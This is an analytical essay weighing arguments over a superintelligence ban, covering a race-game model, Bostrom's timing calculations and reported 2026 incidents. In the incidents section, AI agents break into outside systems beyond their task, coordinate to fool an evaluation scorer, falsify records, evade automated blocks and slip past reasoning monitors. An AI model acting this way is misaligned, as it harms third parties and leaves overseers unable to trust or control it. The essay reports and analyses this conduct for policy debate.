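| 3 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
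| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | about 780 million times | 13 months |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the historical rate of improvement from 3 to 60. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty. The rates at the bottom of the table are unlikely to continue for five years. They also come from a period when companies tested new methods in ever larger experiments. A compute limit would end those experiments and so slow the improvement even without a research ban.

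The top row supports a research ban, even an imperfect one. If the ban only reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the total gain after five years would be about a thirtieth as large. The ban would also reduce the overhang that Belrose feared, because fewer unused improvements would have accumulated by the time the halt ended. However, these yearly averages hide sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. One discovery like that, made in secret or just before the treaty took effect, would use up much of the margin.

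### Would a rival carry on?

The most common objection is that whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered the 2025 statement by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

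In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when a selfish state would prefer to stop. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, but the paper includes its formulas, so anyone can check the results.

In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control of the system. A state that pauses does not create this risk. If humans keep control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If humans lose control, each state loses *C*.

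Let *r* be the 15% risk, *R* the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *σ* the uncertainty about who can build a superintelligence, or whether anyone can. Set *B* = *r*/*σ*. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *R* − 1.

If the rival races, the state does better by pausing only when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) × *R* − 1.

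Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). The thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each stops whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, each prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. This is the assurance game that may also describe the AI laboratories. Greater uncertainty makes stopping more attractive. With *σ* = 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

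The model partly supports the critics, though. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it should stop once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival carries on. The rival should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader should stop while the rival tries to overtake it, which is what opponents of an American halt fear.

The assumptions also favour a pause. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, and does so with no risk, so "pausing" here means slow and perfectly careful development. Under the prohibition that the 2025 statement calls for, nobody would win while it lasted, and a government that expected great benefits from superintelligence would find that much less attractive. The model also omits secret cheating and has only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a stable pause less likely.

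Still, the paper shows that the race objection is incomplete, because a rival that expected to die in the attempt would gain nothing by continuing. For leaders who believed that racing carried a 15% risk of human extinction, *C* would surely be far above 8.9. The disagreement is therefore about what leaders believe, or could come to believe. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

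Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite expert statements, polls and the 2023 summit at which 28 countries acknowledged that frontier AI might cause catastrophes. This is weak evidence about what a government would give up, since attending a summit requires almost no sacrifice. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

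An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up within a couple of years, so they propose giving members access to chips and denying it to everyone else. Many countries that wanted AI would probably join if that were the only way to get the hardware. The threat of airstrikes is harder to assess. It might deter a small country, but few governments would carry it out against a nuclear power.

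### Surveillance and government power

Hodak and Kurzweil both feared that enforcing such limits would require something like a police state. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book arguing for a ban, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this concern on a page titled *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* The page argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that banning one more would be "a drop in the bucket". It adds that the ban would bind governments as well as companies, and that it need not intrude on ordinary people if it comes soon, while AI development still takes huge numbers of specialised chips.

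The reply is fair for the general public, but the intrusion on researchers would be severe. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list measures that a halt might use, including tracking the location of key researchers and monitoring their computers. They acknowledge that using all of these measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". They also say that several of the less intrusive tools, such as chips that report their own location, do not yet have a working prototype. A treaty that came into force soon would therefore depend more heavily on inspectors and informers.

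Supporters of the treaty answer that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues expect that, without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of it. If it obeyed them, they could hold more power than any government ever has. This is a serious point, but Scher and colleagues are comparing a treaty with no effective regulation. Strict national licensing, for example, might also keep such a small group from controlling a superintelligence, without letting Chinese and American officials question each other's scientists.

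The draft has some protections against abuse. A country that attacks another must publicly explain why, stop once the danger has passed, and not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was justified. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The protections would therefore restrain smaller countries much more than the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty could be misused and suggest narrower powers and more openness as remedies. A more independent review body would help too, though neither superpower seems likely to agree to one.

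### Will it be harder to impose limits later?

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that if governments wait until the danger is clearer, it may be too late to act. He lists fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, entirely new approaches to AI, and the creation, public release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

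Creating such a model matters so much because using one is far easier than making one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch everyone who might be running it, not only the few companies able to train one.

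The draft treaty already looks vulnerable on this point. Scher and colleagues let people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. A year later, employees of the leading companies thought automated AI research could be close. If a model can do research, a ban that relies on interviewing human researchers will miss much of the work. A treaty signed now would probably have to control how people use some existing models, which would be a greater burden than Scher and colleagues planned for.

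Other developments on Barnett's list are merely hard to reverse. Smugglers move chips to places where inspectors will not find them, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train one model across many small sites. Economies may come to depend so heavily on AI that voters will not accept limits. He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments may pass one without noticing.

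Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few countries, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report their systems' capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. He does not yet ask them to stop anything. People who doubt that a ban is necessary could support most of these measures as insurance, and some overlap with the reporting and auditing rules that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

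The argument is more persuasive for modest preparations than for an immediate ban. If the points of no return are invisible, someone could have made the same case for acting at once in 2015 or 2020, and a ban in either year would have been premature. Preparations also have drawbacks. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres. That would make chips easier to locate, but it would give a handful of cloud companies more control over who can use AI and any future government an easy way to cut off people it disliked.

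## Nick Bostrom's estimate of what delay costs

Barnett worries that governments will restrain AI too late. But if a superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, restraint would also lead to deaths, and a halt lasting decades would lead to a great many. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay could be justified despite those deaths. His answer shocked some people who knew his earlier work, which had helped make human extinction through AI a serious subject, though he still thinks the danger is real.

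Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades anyway. He counts about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, to which some writers compare it. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation, the small daily chance of dying adds up. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but only up to a point, because the patient may die first.

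Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live in the future, so extinction would look far worse. He left that perspective for a later paper, which he says he may never write. He also treats the launch of a superintelligence as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds.

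### Now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, because at a constant yearly risk *m* it is 1/*m*, or 1/0.0007 in this case.

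If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and people could expect only 60 more years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Even that is far above the 5% that the median researcher gave in the 2023 survey.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount future years by 3% annually, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33. The limit then drops to about 44%.

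### How long to wait

People could also delay building advanced AI rather than build it now or never. Safety research might lower the risk in the meantime, so Bostrom asks when another year of waiting stops being worthwhile.

Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose research cuts that chance by 10% a year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 0.1*p*. But a person with an average of 40 years left has, in this model, a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Dying during the wait is a loss only if the launch would have gone well, so the cost of the year is about 0.025 × (1 − *p*). The gain and the cost are equal when

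0.1*p* = 0.025 × (1 − *p*),

or *p* = 20%. Bostrom does the calculation in continuous time and also gives people credit for the ordinary life they enjoy while they wait. His break-even risk is

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%,

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous equivalent of a 10% yearly fall in risk. Above 19% it is better to wait, and below 19% it is better to launch. A risk that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years to fall that far, since 0.5 × 0.9<sup>9.4</sup> ≈ 0.19.

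This simplifies a lot, because it assumes that somebody knows the risk, that the risk falls steadily and that one decision-maker controls the date. But it reproduces the paper's table of waiting times, some of which appear here.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
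| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(One entry in the full table looks like a slip. For a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

In the model, long waits are best when the risk is high and research makes slow progress. If progress is fast, the risk soon falls low enough to launch. If there is no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so launching at once is best even when the risk is 95%, which is strange advice for anyone who cares about more than their own life expectancy.

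The model also assumes too many deaths during a short wait. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. People now alive may have an average of forty years left, but most of their deaths are far in the future. At today's death rate of about 0.8%, the break-even risk would be about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would be nearly twenty years. The best death rate to use is somewhere between 0.8% and 2.5%, because the people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age.

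A year's delay means at most about 62 million lives lost, while each percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million lost in expectation. If only present lives count, a one-year pause is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

Bostrom goes on to vary what people want. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls 10% a year:

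- With 3% discounting, the best wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less.
- If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.
- If people are also reluctant to gamble with their lives, to a degree typical of studies in health economics, it rises again to 8.4 years.

Discounting matters much more when safety research is slow. If the risk is 50% and never falls, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

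The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom thinks those who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour a shorter delay.

### Pausing late and pausing badly

Bostrom thinks safety research will probably advance in a burst once researchers have a system capable of superintelligent work and can examine it directly, before they release it widely. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, after which progress slows again. If the risk is 50% at the start, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is ready. A decision-maker who could also speed up the earlier stage should do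 so and still pause for 1.3 years at the end.

Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His position resembles Belrose's argument that safety researchers need the newest models, but she opposed a pause, while he wants a short one at the end.

The plan is weak because the model assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. In the model, researchers can test a finished system in the laboratory for a year at no risk. If a system capable of a takeover is already dangerous during testing, the late pause loses much of its advantage, and it may be safer to stop before anyone has built the system.

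Timing is also a problem. In issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic suggests that critics might compare Bostrom's advice to catching a falling knife, since someone has to recognise the right moment and act on it. Developers close to the most valuable technology in history will have strong reasons to think that the moment has not quite come.

Bostrom shares some of Belrose's doubts about pauses, such as the overhang and research moving to less careful places, and adds others. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. A pause would also prolong the period in which people face the dangers of existing AI without the help of better systems.

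Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A swimmer who dreads cold water can keep putting off the plunge, even though each delay is supposed to be short. A government could do something similar even if every official were consistent. If the officials in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they and their successors will always have a personal reason to wait a few more decades.

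Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is, and they apply unequally to different kinds of pause. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer and might exempt the armed forces. A worldwide prohibition could close that loophole, but he thinks it is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

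He is more open to a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Such a pause is much closer to what Hassabis and Amodei have said they would accept than to the draft treaty.

### What the model leaves out

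The estimate's most serious omission is future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier papers stressed the huge number of people who might live in the distant future. He calls their exclusion "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them as mere results of a calculation.

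A similar dispute arose on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another user that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but that he thought it was worth studying on its own because it might be part of a more plausible view. When the commenter insisted that no society should base its decisions on such a view, Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

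The commenter is right, and the difference changes the numbers a lot. For someone who cared only about humanity's survival, the drawback of waiting would be the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls 10% a year, the break-even point is about 1% instead of 19%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is about 38 years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

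Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the acceptable delay. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. In the basic model, starting from a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, they could then wait nearly twenty years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those now alive. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that people want much more than long and pleasant lives, and that few would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He may be right, but people answer questions about tiny probabilities and enormous benefits poorly,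 and nobody seems to have asked them this one carefully.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds a superintelligence. When a LessWrong commenter made a related objection, Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a company that launches a superintelligence would be risking eight billion lives without asking most of those people, whereas a patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own.

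The benefits are also uncertain. In his model, Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would quickly give very long lives to everyone, including the poor. Yet when he discusses weaker AI, he notes that new medicines need long trials and take time to spread around the world. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify a considerably longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. The draft treaty would leave AI for drug discovery legal, and if such narrower systems could deliver much of the medical progress, a halt would cause far fewer deaths than he assumes.

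The model also doesn't count loss of control as a harm in itself. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than 97%, and plausibly 100%. A takeover that left people alive, healthy and powerless would count as a success unless it also made their lives worse. Many people who fear a takeover would reject the model for that reason alone.

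The 97% figure has drawn the most criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can be read as the share of humanity expected to die. A LessWrong commenter observed that, by the simple model, it would then also be better to kill 97% of people if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the figure shows only when life expectancy rises. He built the later models because the first one ignores so much. He added that killing people by lottery might be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology advance.

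Bostrom states that his paper supports no particular policy. But its memorable lines are about surgery and harbours, and a LessWrong commenter expected people to quote them as a general case for speeding up AI development. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström writes that the thought of the paper falling into policymakers' hands gives him nightmares. Bostrom has also been inconsistent about how confident he is. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

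### Permanent bans and temporary halts

Bostrom's arithmetic also gives a limit on how long a halt could be worthwhile. Suppose a halt of *T* years would remove the danger completely. In his basic model, a person now alive has a chance of e<sup>−*T*/40</sup> of surviving until the halt ends, compared with 1 − *p* if the launch happens today. Leaving aside the ordinary years lived in between, which hardly matter beside 1,400, the halt is better than an immediate launch if

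*T* < −40 × ln(1 − *p*).

At a 10% risk, the figure Scher and colleagues use, the limit is about four years, or about thirteen at today's death rate. A halt of several decades at that risk would do people now alive more harm than good if Bostrom's assumptions about medicine are right. Defenders of the treaty therefore need either a higher estimate of the risk or some concern for future generations, and most of them have both. At a 95% risk the limit is about 120 years, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still want a century-long halt.

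A permanent ban is much harder to defend. In the basic model, it is the best choice only if the risk is above 97% and no amount of research will ever lower it. Discounting lowers that threshold, but a permanent ban is still best only if the risk never falls. Counting future generations doesn't justify a permanent ban either, if superintelligence could eventually be made safe and would protect humanity from other disasters. Bengio's standard, a system incapable of harming people, would make a ban permanent in practice.

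The case against temporary halts is weaker. Bostrom's basic model ignores future generations and overstates how many people die each year, but even so, waiting for years is best if the risk is 50% and research lowers it by a tenth annually. Anyone who cites him against a pause of a year or two has to argue that the risk is already low, that waiting would not reduce it, or that governments would manage the pause badly.

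## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as evidence for a ban

Until 2026, the case for fearing an AI takeover rested mostly on theory, expert estimates and laboratory experiments. That summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and politicians soon cited the break-ins as a reason for a ban. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Google has also confirmed a case. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models got into real companies' systems during tests, but most of the published evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

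### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Each received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

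The best account of what followed is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI chose the period they could study and could redact private information.

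On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible discovered that it could leave notes for other agents in a software store they all used. More than 50 agents were posting there within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. When the founder of the message board was running out of computing budget, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more budget left. That agent then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. The agents developed rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs, and later began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The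 rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied.

The agents broke in to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by handing it in. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running.

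Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model classify their reasons. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared computers or passwords that might be useful in general. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes the agents' purpose as finding answers to an assignment, but that was only part of their purpose.

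The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was "outside intended scope" but added that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did.

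OpenAI had some warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board on 27 June, and that staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, the company investigated, wiped the board and restarted its tests on 7 July. Within a day, new agents had found another way to communicate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

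Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same time. The investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, but according to OpenAI, agents continued to compromise more of OpenAI's systems until 19 July.

### The four incidents with Claude models

On 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own, having searched about 141,000 records of its security tests. It later found a fourth, from January. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the real internet.

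In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it had looked for money to buy a phone number that it needed to open an account. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abandon its task.

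The fourth model, an internal research system, stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the events leading up to it, were much more likely to recognise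 that the system was real.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a comparable one about 30% of the time. It is hard to predict real behavior from either figure, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the test was simulated. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

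### What a takeover would require

None of these incidents was an attempt at a takeover. The useful question is how many of the ingredients were present.

| Ingredient | What a takeover would require | OpenAI's agents | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | A lasting aim that human control gets in the way of | Passing a test by cheating | Completing an assigned exercise |
| Scale | Enough systems and access to defeat governments and companies | About 1,200 in contact, 700 in the attack | Seven runs, each a single agent |
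| Concealment | Hiding plans from people until they cannot intervene | Common against automated checks, rare and weak against people | None found |
| Persistence | Continuing for months or years, despite setbacks | Several days, with work passed to successors | 10 to 34 hours a run |
| Resistance to correction | Preventing people from switching the system off or changing it | Evaded automated blocks, but no fight against shutdown found | None found |

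The agents in the 2026 break-ins clearly showed coordination and persistence, but on a much smaller scale than a takeover would need, and they showed no clear aim of taking over. The comparison applies only to a sudden takeover, since a slow one would not need any agent to break into anything.

The agents' concealment is hard to judge. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. But the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, and their clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-looking labels on malicious files. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because there was far too much for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the investigators say they could not rule out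 that it had misled them.

An AI system can also escape notice without trying to hide. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitors concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being hurt.

The agents' lack of resistance to correction also proves little. Nobody tried to reason with OpenAI's agents or warned them that they were about to be shut down, so they had little to resist. After Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote noticed that their passwords had stopped working, and some decided to wait, which does not look much like fighting for control.

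Many of the agents were willing to be switched off, and volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs because the results would help the others. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will avoid interruption so they can pursue their aims. The agents' aim by then belonged partly to the group, and an agent could serve it by giving up its own run. This may be worse for human control than an agent that resists being switched off, because switching off one agent would not have ended the project.

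The incidents do support another part of the argument from instrumental convergence. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and computers for general use, and Mythos 5 looked for money. Nobody told them to do this. They did it because these things would help with a narrow task. Researchers had predicted such behavior for years, and it now happens in commercial laboratories.

### Loss of control or bad testing?

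Supporters of a ban see the break-ins as a case of AI systems breaking their developers' limits and then working together against them. Sanders's office quoted three lines that it called secret messages between the agents, including "We should obey collective" and "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

In context, these two lines are less sinister than they sound. Both come from the private reasoning of agents, not from messages, and those agents were deciding whether to give up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn how to cheat on it. "Utility" meant something close to an exam mark. The lines are good evidence that agents will defer to one another in ways nobody planned, but very poor evidence that they were plotting against humanity.

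This reading also does not easily explain why the agents' aims were so modest. They used their access to another company's internal systems to look for clues about a test. At least one avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk too great. If the agents wanted power for its own sake, it is odd that they showed so little interest in anything unconnected with ExploitGym. A supporter can rightly answer that more capable agents might do far more damage in pursuit of equally trivial aims, but that argument depends on future capabilities and not on what happened in July.

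Critics of a ban blame the break-ins on tests that gave agents hacking tasks and then failed to contain them. The tests rewarded breaking into computers, many of the tasks were impossible, and the developers had switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. At OpenAI, agents had also been trained to collaborate in some circumstances. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three it has studied in depth. If so, the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, which is far less burdensome than a ban.

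Bad isolation does not explain a separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. The model had internet access in every run, so the difference between those 9 runs and the other 34 must lie in how it behaved.

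The critics also leave out what the agents knew. Fortune (2026) wrote in a July heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues later found that OpenAI's agents often knew they were exceeding their task, and the instructions had told them to use only one specified weakness. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

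Poor isolation is also an odd thing to offer as reassurance, because OpenAI is one of the richest and most technically able companies in the field, had seen the agents communicating in June, and had closed one hole before the agents found another. Better isolation would surely have prevented this attack, but the record of 2026 gives little reason to assume that companies under competitive pressure will isolate every test of a much stronger system.

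The incidents are therefore strong evidence for some kind of legal limit, but not clearly for a ban on superintelligence. The agents were well below superintelligence, so a law that forbade only that would have left the ExploitGym test legal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that did most of the hacking as an internal prototype "not intended for release", so a law on releases would not have helped much either. Rules for how developers test unreleased models, including isolation, outside inspection and a duty to stop after warnings, would have addressed the failure most directly. Such rules would restrict research and not only products, but far less than a ban would.

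Opponents of restriction can also point to Hugging Face's difficulty in defending itself. According to Fortune, its staff first turned to Anthropic's models, whose safety guardrails blocked much of the work, and then used an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders need strong AI too. It is a better argument for giving trusted defenders fuller access than for leaving development unregulated, since the attacking agents had run without the usual safeguards.

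### Low risk because the models are still weak

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) addressed how close the models of mid-2026 were to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. It supported this rating partly by arguing that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledged that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

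In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

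METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Any bias from this arrangement would presumably favour Anthropic, so the review's criticism is more credible and its agreement slightly less so.

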